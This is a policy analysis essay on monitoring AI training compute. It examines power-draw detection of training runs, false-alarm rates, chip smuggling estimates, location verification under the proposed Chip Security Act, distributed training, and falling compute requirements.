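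A more realistic test is whether an inspector could detect training from the power draw of a whole data center. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to detect this rhythm. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Against the most effective concealment they tried, it missed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations but detected 87% of runs within a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that concealment took 93% more compute.

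These results are encouraging, but the 96% is not quite *d*. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated the power draw. The method also detects training in general, not just prohibited training. If a data center is allowed to do small training runs but not large ones, an inspector can't tell from the rhythm alone which kind is under way.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose that 1 training run in 10,000 is of concern, that *d* is 0.8, and that the system also flags 1% of harmless runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and an average of 0.8 runs of concern, or about 125 false alarms for every true detection.

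More generally, if *p* is the share of runs that are of concern and *f* is the share of harmless runs that the system flags, the number of false alarms per true detection is

*f* (1 − *p*) / (*d* *p*)

In the example, a perfect detection rate would reduce the figure only from 125 to 100, while cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to about 12.5. The designers of such a system should therefore worry more about flagging harmless runs than about missing the last few percent of dangerous ones.

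Compute monitoring has the same base rate problem as airline passenger screening, but on a far smaller scale. If only 200 runs a year exceed the threshold, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about two false alarms a year, which a small team could investigate thoroughly. A lower threshold would bring in many more harmless runs.

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A meter that makes a separate decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms per data center per day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the observations into a single decision about each run. This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the large training run they were looking for.

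Nobody knows how well that would hold up in practice. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The work by Kimpson and colleagues in October doesn't really fill this gap, because they chose the 1% rate themselves and set the detector to match it on simulated data. They acknowledge that some harmless work, such as testing finished models in bulk, may produce a similar rhythm, but nobody knows how often this would happen in a real data center.

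The harm from a false alarm depends on what the authorities do next. A hundred and twenty-five false alarms would be a nuisance if each led only to a letter asking for an explanation, but intolerable if each led to a shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving, if necessary, to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

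But caution takes time, which reduces *a*. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and the system flags it on day 20. If the operator has 30 days to reply and an investigation takes another 60, the authorities reach a conclusion on day 110, after the run has finished. Unreliable flags can therefore make a system ineffective even if it flags nearly every dangerous run, because the authorities can't safely act on a flag until they have checked it.

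### The Board's categories in compute terms

The seven categories that the Board used for its twelve cases have fairly close equivalents for compute.

| What phone records could do | What compute monitoring could do |
|---|---|
| Rule out a US link to a foreign suspect or plot | Confirm that a data center or country is not carrying out a prohibited run |
| Add or confirm details about known suspects or plots | Confirm what a known developer has declared |
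| Help set priorities in an urgent case | Show quickly which clusters could have trained a dangerous model |
| Identify an unknown suspect | Identify an unknown developer or chip buyer |
| Reveal that a known suspect had entered the United States | Reveal that a restricted company had gained access to chips |
| Lead to the discovery of a plot | Lead to the discovery of an undeclared run |
| Help disrupt a plot | Help stop a run before it finishes |

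The Board gave little credit for confirming details that the FBI already had, but for a regulator who wants to know what leading developers are doing, confirming their declarations is a large part of the job. The Board was also unimpressed by searches that found nothing. Under an international agreement, however, finding no violations may be the most valuable result, because a government that is holding back its own AI development wants to know that its rivals are doing the same.

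That reassurance depends on *c* × *d*. The third factor, *a*, doesn't matter here because there is nothing to act on. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is carrying out a prohibited run. If *c* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.8, the system would flag such a run 72% of the time, and finding nothing reduces the 10% to about 3%. But if a violator would probably go outside the system, so that *c* is only 0.2, finding nothing reduces it only to about 8.5%. A government that mistook average coverage for the chance of covering a violator's run would feel much safer than it was.

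The Board also asked whether less intrusive tools could have produced the same result. For leading developers, the obvious alternative is to ask them for the information. For rented compute, the comparison with telephone records is unusually close, because cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A government could request one suspicious customer's records, much as the FBI could request one suspect's calls. Anyone who wants reports on every customer should have to explain what those reports would add.

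Officials can make a targeted request only if they know whom to ask about. The NSA's searches started from a suspicious number, so someone had usually done part of the investigation already. An official looking for undeclared training may have no such lead, and if the violator owns the chips, there is no cloud company to ask. The remaining alternatives are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which Baker and colleagues consider the most readily available ways to verify an agreement. A power meter has no unique value if an employee would have reported the training run anyway.

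### How the two cases differ

Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which very few organizations can afford. The Board demanded strong evidence largely because the NSA's program reached nearly every American, and that reason is much weaker for compute monitoring. It would become stronger if dangerous training came to need fewer chips and governments lowered their monitoring thresholds in response.

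The records are also less personal than telephone records, since a power reading doesn't reveal whom anyone calls at night. It may reveal trade secrets, and companies will object to that, but harm to a company's competitive position is different from harm to a person's private life.

A terrorist cell can plan an attack with a few phone calls, whereas a very large training run needs thousands of chips and tens of megawatts, which leaves more to detect. But Scher and Thiergart assume that the people trying to defeat the monitoring will work for well-resourced states, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that an operator hiding a run knows exactly how their detector works. Terrorists probably knew much less about how the NSA's database worked, since the government did not acknowledge it until June 2013. Because of these differences, the NSA program's failure to find unknown plots is a poor guide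 to how well anyone could detect large training runs.

Results from cooperative companies are also a poor guide to how well a measure would work against states. Ansari argues that protections built into chips need only make evasion more expensive than compliance for commercial firms, but that the realistic goal against states is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. A measure could easily meet the commercial standard and still be inadequate for a treaty.

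The most important difference is that the telephone records program had a track record. Nobody has anything like the Board's twelve cases for compute monitoring, so the Board's finding is not evidence that compute monitoring fails. The Board's method applies to compute monitoring better than its conclusion does. Supporters should still expect some skepticism, because the NSA also had a plausible account of how its program would work, and that account turned out to be mostly wrong.

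### Usage figures and customers' data

Compute monitoring is less intrusive than the telephone program only if it is limited to facts about machines. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), distinguishes between making cloud companies report usage figures and making them open customers' encrypted data. Usage figures include how much compute a customer used and for how long. The encrypted data could reveal what a customer's model was for.

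Lu expects the Fourth Amendment to give usage figures little protection because the customer has already shared them with a company that records them in the course of business, the same reason Judge Pauley gave for dialed numbers. Encrypted data is different because the customer has taken steps to hide it, and the big cloud companies sell services designed so that even they cannot read the data. Lu argues that customers can reasonably expect privacy for encrypted data, although the courts have not settled the question.

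Cloud companies could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are lenient about rules that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, so Lu thinks a court would probably defer to the government even if a company argued that usage reports would not stop malicious foreign customers. But Lu considers an order to build a way around the company's own encryption to be compelled speech, and such an order would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If malicious customers could avoid the measure, that would weigh heavily against it.

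This is a prediction, and the part about encryption is contestable. Some scholars think that purely functional software is not speech. When the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an attacker's iPhone in 2016, the bureau got into the phone by other means before the courts fully resolved the issue.

The distinction between the two kinds of monitoring is also not clear-cut. The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 covered large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. A company can tell from usage figures that a customer is training a large model, but not whether that model would be good at hacking. Lu therefore recommends that governments ask only for objective usage figures, but concedes that monitoring may become less useful as regulators receive less information. With usage figures alone, *d* in the formula might be high for large runs but low for dangerous ones.

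Chips may eventually reduce this trade-off by confirming that a customer had followed a rule without revealing anything else. Ansari judges that this still needs research, particularly for training runs that use many chips at once.

### Does a lighter intrusion need less proof?

There is a good case that a slight intrusion requires less evidence of effectiveness. Both the Board and the U.S. Supreme Court were prepared to accept weaker evidence in such cases. If a few dozen companies have to report figures they already keep, the burden is small, so even a modest chance of learning something useful could justify it. Requiring strong evidence first would mean doing without an undemanding measure that may well help.

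Skeptics can reply that a measure is often light because it reveals very little, so its benefit may also be close to zero. They can add that defenders of the telephone program also called it light, because analysts looked at so few people's records. An ineffective measure can also do harm without invading anyone's privacy. Ansari warns that proposals ignoring evasion can create a false sense of security and delay better ones, and that laws should not depend on technology that does not yet exist.

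Both sides are partly right, because the evidence a monitoring measure needs depends both on how intrusive it is and on how much others will rely on its results. A domestic reporting duty intrudes little, and if it turns out to reveal little, the government can repeal it after some unnecessary paperwork. A power meter on a foreign data center may intrude just as little. But if a government stops training its own most advanced models because the meter shows no violation, it needs to know whether the chance of detecting one is 90% or 20%. For that use, there should be strong evidence that the meter works, even if it intrudes on nobody.

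## Chip smuggling as a test of coverage

Enforcement of US export controls on AI chips is the closest thing compute monitoring has to a track record. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still been getting them there, usually through buyers in third countries. As late as 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. There is now plenty of evidence, although most of it is allegations and estimates.

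### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, a practice that was generally legal at the time.

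Public smuggling allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from two cases. In one, US prosecutors say that people at the server maker Super Micro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 are in China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none are.

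The known total of smuggled chips depends on enforcement as much as on smuggling. Without the Super Micro indictment, it would be about 140,000. That single case doubled the total, even though the indictment didn't change how many chips had crossed the border.

Epoch's researchers estimate total smuggling by first discounting the allegations, since some may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, and then dividing by the share of smuggling they think has come to light. A rough version of the calculation uses the midpoints of the model's ranges and so includes three quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips. Adding the smaller cases and taking 80% of the sum, the model's median for the accuracy of the reporting, leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the total is 150,000 / 0.25 = 600,000. The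 full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

The one-quarter detection rate is an assumption, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The researchers' 90% range runs from 10% to 80%, although a note to the same estimate puts the top at 60%. With the same 150,000 chips, a rate of 10% would imply a total of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would imply about 190,000. Most of the uncertainty in this count therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

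A second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters can therefore find the sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass them. Journalists found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, but the assumed volume per seller ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This estimate does not use the detection rate, so it is a useful check on the first. Averaging the two simulations gives the 660,000 figure.

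Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converted both into H100-equivalents:

| Period | Earlier estimate (interval) | Epoch AI (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
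| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | Combined: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Over both years, Epoch's figure is 47% higher in computing capacity but only 23% higher in number of chips, because its researchers think smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips. The intervals overlap heavily, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's model of the resale market also borrows from CNAS.

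### A registry with 97% of the world's chips

Suppose a government sets up a registry of AI chips, and everyone except the smugglers and their customers fills it in honestly. On the central estimate, the registry would hold 97% of the world's AI compute. It would be excellent for estimating total compute but useless to an export-control official, who is looking for the other 3%. If the registry picked up half of the smuggled chips, its apparent coverage would rise only from 97% to 98.5%. The coverage term *c* therefore has to refer to the prohibited activity, not to all chips.

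The missing 3% is also a lot of compute, about 23 times the 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. Much of this capacity is probably too scattered for runs of that size, because smugglers sell many of the chips in small lots. But Grunewald told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into a data center.

A registry would probably list many smuggled chips at the wrong address. Diversion often starts with an apparently lawful sale to a company in a third country, so the seller has a record of the first buyer. A false entry is more useful to an investigator than a missing one, because it gives them something to check.

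Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a check in which the authorities pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send in those chips within a day or two. If 37% of a company's chips were missing, as the figures for Megaspeed would suggest, the chance that ten randomly chosen chips were all present would be 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. A very small sample would therefore expose a large diversion if the authorities know what the company bought. The check would work less well against a shell company that bought 200 chips and has since disappeared.

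### Paper declarations and site audits

The Super Micro case is the best available test of the checks that exporters and officials already use. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a sales manager in Taiwan, a contractor named Willy Sun, and Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to Converge Digest, prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in a few weeks in April and May 2025, and that false records and staged inspections misled both the company's compliance staff and US authorities.

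Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the sales manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that a scheme existed, but no trial has tested the prosecutors' account of its size.

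If that account is right, paper declarations and site audits both failed against a well-organized scheme that had help from inside the exporter. The audit failure matters more, because documents can be forged and officials would normally use audits to check them.

Avellar and Grunewald still rate site inspections as highly effective. They think inspectors can avoid a repeat by verifying whom they are dealing with and testing that the equipment works. Those changes are sensible, but the rating is Avellar and Grunewald's own judgment, and inspections went badly in the one large case where people tried hard to deceive inspectors.

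The case also shows that finding smuggling is different from stopping it. Catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so the detection rate in Epoch's model includes chips discovered long after they had reached China. If a quarter of smuggled chips are eventually discovered, officials could be intercepting a much smaller share.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of chip smuggling. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It reported that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties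 to China, but that is far from proof that the company diverted any chips.

These findings are useful because they do not depend on prosecutors and they identify some of the final buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. They also show how little public records capture. At the prices in the Super Micro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $12 billion, and the purchases and shipments C4ADS itemized come to roughly 0.1% of that. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

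### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification is meant to avoid relying on what owners and exporters report. The most developed version uses a cryptographic key inside the chip, which lets the chip prove its identity, and a network of "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, then

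distance ≤ 150 × *t* kilometers

A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot locate a missing chip. It also doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data on it.

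Avellar and Grunewald compare it with the alternatives:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Inspections by live video | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Site inspections | High | Invasive |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing the chip's replies | High | Not invasive |

If these ratings are right, timing replies would pass a least-intrusive-means test more easily than inspections would. It would also be cheap. Grunewald's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites a lower estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen landmarks.

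There is little evidence that location verification works. Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100 chips, using ordinary rented servers as landmarks. Nvidia has built its own version, which can estimate which country a chip is in. According to The Decoder, its accuracy is similar to that of other internet-based location services. But customers choose whether to install it, as TechInformed notes, and smugglers presumably won't. These trials show that a chip's location can be measured. To estimate a detection rate, someone would have to run the system on many exported chips, including some whose owners are trying to defeat it.

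Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that determined evaders could interfere with the measurement, and Ansari judges that strongly tamper-resistant versions still need research. The method also cannot track chips during shipping and storage, and investigators have found that diversion typically happens in transit. This gap matters less if the authorities know when each chip should have been switched on, because a chip that never reports from its approved site is then suspicious even if nobody saw it being diverted.

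False alarms should be manageable too, because smuggled chips are far more common among chips than terrorists are among phone users. Suppose that 3% of a million registered chips are in China and never reply, and that on a given day 1% of the rest fail to reply because of faults or maintenance. That gives 30,000 true alarms and 9,700 false ones, so about three in four alarms are true. Waiting a week before acting would remove many of the false alarms, since faulty chips usually come back online. A smuggler who could fake replies would not trigger an alarm.

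### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the US government require some form of verification. The 2025 Senate version gave exporters 180 days to equip chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Later versions are looser. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*), and its sponsor offered a revised text for the annual defense bill in June.

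*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a signal timed by a landmark server, a periodic site audit, or a regular statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The rule would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already in China.

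Letting the department choose the mechanisms is a weakness, because it could try to satisfy the law with periodic audits and company statements, the kinds of checks that apparently failed in the Super Micro case. The law requires "reliable verification", which offers some protection. Follow-up is also uncertain, because the department can require companies to report chips that fail a check but doesn't have to. Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, wants a stricter law under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

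As of December 5, 2026, the act is close to becoming law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it as one of three chip bills expected in the Senate's version of the defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and congressional leaders were expected to release the package within days.

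The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. If Foster is right, "infeasible" is wrong. "Untested" is mostly fair, but the industry is partly responsible, since the companies that make and sell the chips are best placed to run a test.

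Other critics worry about the feature's consequences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit it. Nvidia fears that foreign customers will see any tracking as a back door and buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. That overstates Huizenga's June text, which does not direct the department to require kill switches but does not ban them either.

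Privacy is a smaller concern, since a chip's location, like a power reading, reveals little about any person. The record of users is more sensitive, particularly for companies that do not want competitors or the US government to know how much compute they have. Some countries also restrict the export of such data, and the text requires the department to take their laws into account.

A less intrusive tool than location verification may be available first. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling, according to New Kerala (2026). wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the bill as awaiting action in the House. A scheme as large as the one prosecutors describe at Super Micro needs many participants, any of whom might report it for a reward. To claim that location verification has unique value, its supporters would have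 to show that it finds diversions informants miss, or finds diversions sooner than informants do.

### Does smuggling show that monitoring is needed or that it fails?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act treat smuggling as proof that the United States needs more monitoring. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* quotes the House committee on China calling the Super Micro case a "wake-up call". A skeptic can argue from the same case that monitoring does not work, since the servers reached China despite export controls, company checks and inspections.

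Both are partly right. Smuggling on this scale shows that the existing checks fall short, which is one of the things a government should establish before adding a new measure. It is also evidence against relying on documents and announced visits. But it is hardly evidence for or against timed signals from chips, because exporters did not have to use them.

The skeptic's reading is also incomplete, because Epoch AI's list of cases excludes attempts known to have failed and so cannot show how many chips the controls kept out. China might have bought several million H100-equivalents if sales had been unrestricted, in which case the estimated 660,000 smuggled would be a partial success for the controls. But the estimate is also compatible with Chinese companies having obtained nearly all the chips they wanted at a higher price.

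Counting the smuggling cases discovered after a new requirement takes effect would not show whether smuggling had fallen, because the count also depends on the share that officials catch. Suppose that smugglers move 400,000 H100-equivalents in the year before the requirement and officials discover 100,000 of them, then discover 150,000 in the year after. Total smuggling has fallen to 300,000 if officials now catch half of it, but has risen to 600,000 if they still catch a quarter.

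The total volume smuggled would be more informative, but the estimates are too rough. For 2025 the central figure is 480,000 and the interval starts at 189,000, so even if smuggling fell by half, to 240,000, it would still be within that interval. Resale prices, which Epoch AI puts at up to 1.5 to 2 times the original price, may show a change in smuggling more clearly. If neither prices nor supply in China changed much, the requirement would probably have failed, however many chips it flagged.

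The most direct evidence would be the share of exported chips that their owners can produce on request, measured the same way before and after. Officials would also need to know how quickly they learn of a missing chip, and whether Chinese buyers have switched to renting compute abroad.

A simple comparison could still mislead, because demand also changes. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months. Someone comparing the months before and after the restriction could have blamed weaker enforcement when the cause was probably a surge in demand. The defense bill may cause the same confusion because, according to Faisal, it would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

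The June text partly addresses this problem by letting the department require different mechanisms in different regions. If missing chips became rarer where the department required timed signals but not where it relied on audits, a general fall in demand would not explain the difference well. The text also requires a review of the mechanisms' effectiveness within two years, including an estimate of what it would cost to circumvent them on a large scale. It does not require a count of missing chips before the rule takes effect, and without one the reviewers would have little to compare their results with.

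## Distributed training and efficiency gains

Smuggling reduces a monitoring system's coverage, but coverage can also shrink without anyone breaking the law, because the technology changes. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, and each year they need less compute to train a model of a given ability. A system that would have detected nearly every dangerous run when officials tested it could miss most of them a few years later, even if every sensor still worked.

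### Training across many sites

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so developers have usually put them in one place with very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer and then send the others a compressed record of its changes to the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. Large companies can link their own data centers, and volunteers or small firms can pool their chips over the internet.

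A large company can now spread a training run across distant sites with little added time or expense. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. On a smaller scale, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over fairly ordinary connections. In the paper's experiments, models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

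This kind of distribution doesn't hide much, because the sites in Epoch AI's example have 300 to 800 megawatts each, and satellites can reliably find anything above about 10 megawatts.

Training runs over the internet are harder to monitor but much smaller. The largest is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as open to anyone with suitable hardware. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Orion-100B has more parameters than either, but its developers stopped training it after about two days because of the cost, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

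These runs can be compared by their training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. INTELLECT-1, trained over the internet in 2024, and Grok 4, which xAI trained in its own data center, are included as reference points.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
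| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| Grok 4 | not public | not public | about 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 50 times |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading model from 2025. It scored 67.1% on one broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained with nearly twice the compute. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

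The developers' efficiency figures are high, but they mostly measure speed. Covenant-72B's chips spent 94.5% of the time computing and the rest waiting for data, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Cruz puts Orion-100B at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. None of these figures measures how much extra compute a distributed run needs to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates this from published experiments, in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need 1.5^4.4, or about 6, times as much compute as one. This extrapolates far beyond eight sites, and the Google result suggests that the loss across a few sites may already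 be smaller.

Epoch AI also estimated when internet runs might catch up with frontier runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown 5-fold a year, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (Epoch AI says five and a half). But Epoch AI doubts that the organizers can find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

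A regulator with a fixed threshold has less time than that, because the threshold doesn't rise with the frontier. Covenant-72B used 21 times less compute than the EU's threshold and 210 times less than California's. If the compute used in internet training runs keeps growing 20-fold a year, a run would cross the EU's threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and California's within two years. That growth may not continue, since Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B came later and used less compute than Covenant-72B.

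### Does monitoring compute mean monitoring all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole project rests on a misunderstanding. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a misleading name for a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software. The abstract concludes that governing AI would require controls on all of these at once, including chips, cloud companies and the internet itself. Ansari reports that Mueller considers such control unrealistic at best, and Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature. Ansari also thinks that if distributed training keeps growing, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

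Mueller's argument is strong against proposals to govern every use of machine learning but weaker against compute monitoring, whose supporters mostly want to find a few very large training runs. Those runs still depend on specialized chips that few companies make. Even Covenant-72B, which in principle anyone could join, required hardware that Cruz estimates costs about $50 an hour to rent.

Supporters can also reply that a complete registry would list a training run's chips whether they were at one site or a hundred. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. On Epoch AI's figures, distributing a run also requires more chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days at one site would take about 43,500 across eight sites and 174,000 across 10,000.

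A developer can use a few big sites, which add little overhead but are visible from space, or many small ones, which are harder to see but need several times as many chips. This tradeoff is a real obstacle to secret training, though a smaller one if the chips are already missing from the registry, since 174,000 chips is only about a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China.

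The reply has other limits. Scher and Thiergart concede that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor relatively small facilities. Locating the chips also doesn't show that they are working together. If a developer rents chips from several cloud companies and divides a run among them, each company may see nothing unusual unless they share information.

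Consumer graphics cards are a different problem, because no proposed registry would cover them. At the pace of Pluralis-8B's 330 contributors, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need roughly 50,000 contributors for a hundred days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need roughly 500,000. These estimates don't include any efficiency lost in coordinating so many contributors.

A distributed training run that depends on a large number of strangers could not recruit them in secret, so an authority would probably learn of the run from its website. In the formula for stopping a run, *c* × *d* × *a*, the detection rate *d* would therefore be high. The weak factor would be *a*, the chance of acting in time, because a run with no central operator has nobody a regulator can order to stop it.

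For now, Mueller's conclusion doesn't follow for the largest runs. It would become much more plausible if dangerous models came to need only the kind of hardware people have at home.

### The falling compute cost of a capability

How soon that could happen depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less. Better algorithms and better training data both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a capability takes *C* FLOP today and the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it takes

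*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* = 8, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁵ × 2⁻³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, which is an eighth of the EU threshold.

The 8-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Its data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Most newer estimates indicate faster progress. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

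MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports even faster progress. MIRI is a research group that wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and the post is by Aaron Scher, who also wrote about verification with Thiergart. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each level of performance. That compute fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and 60-fold in an average using his own weights. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

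Scher calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. That is the relevant rate for a threshold meant to monitor a known capability.

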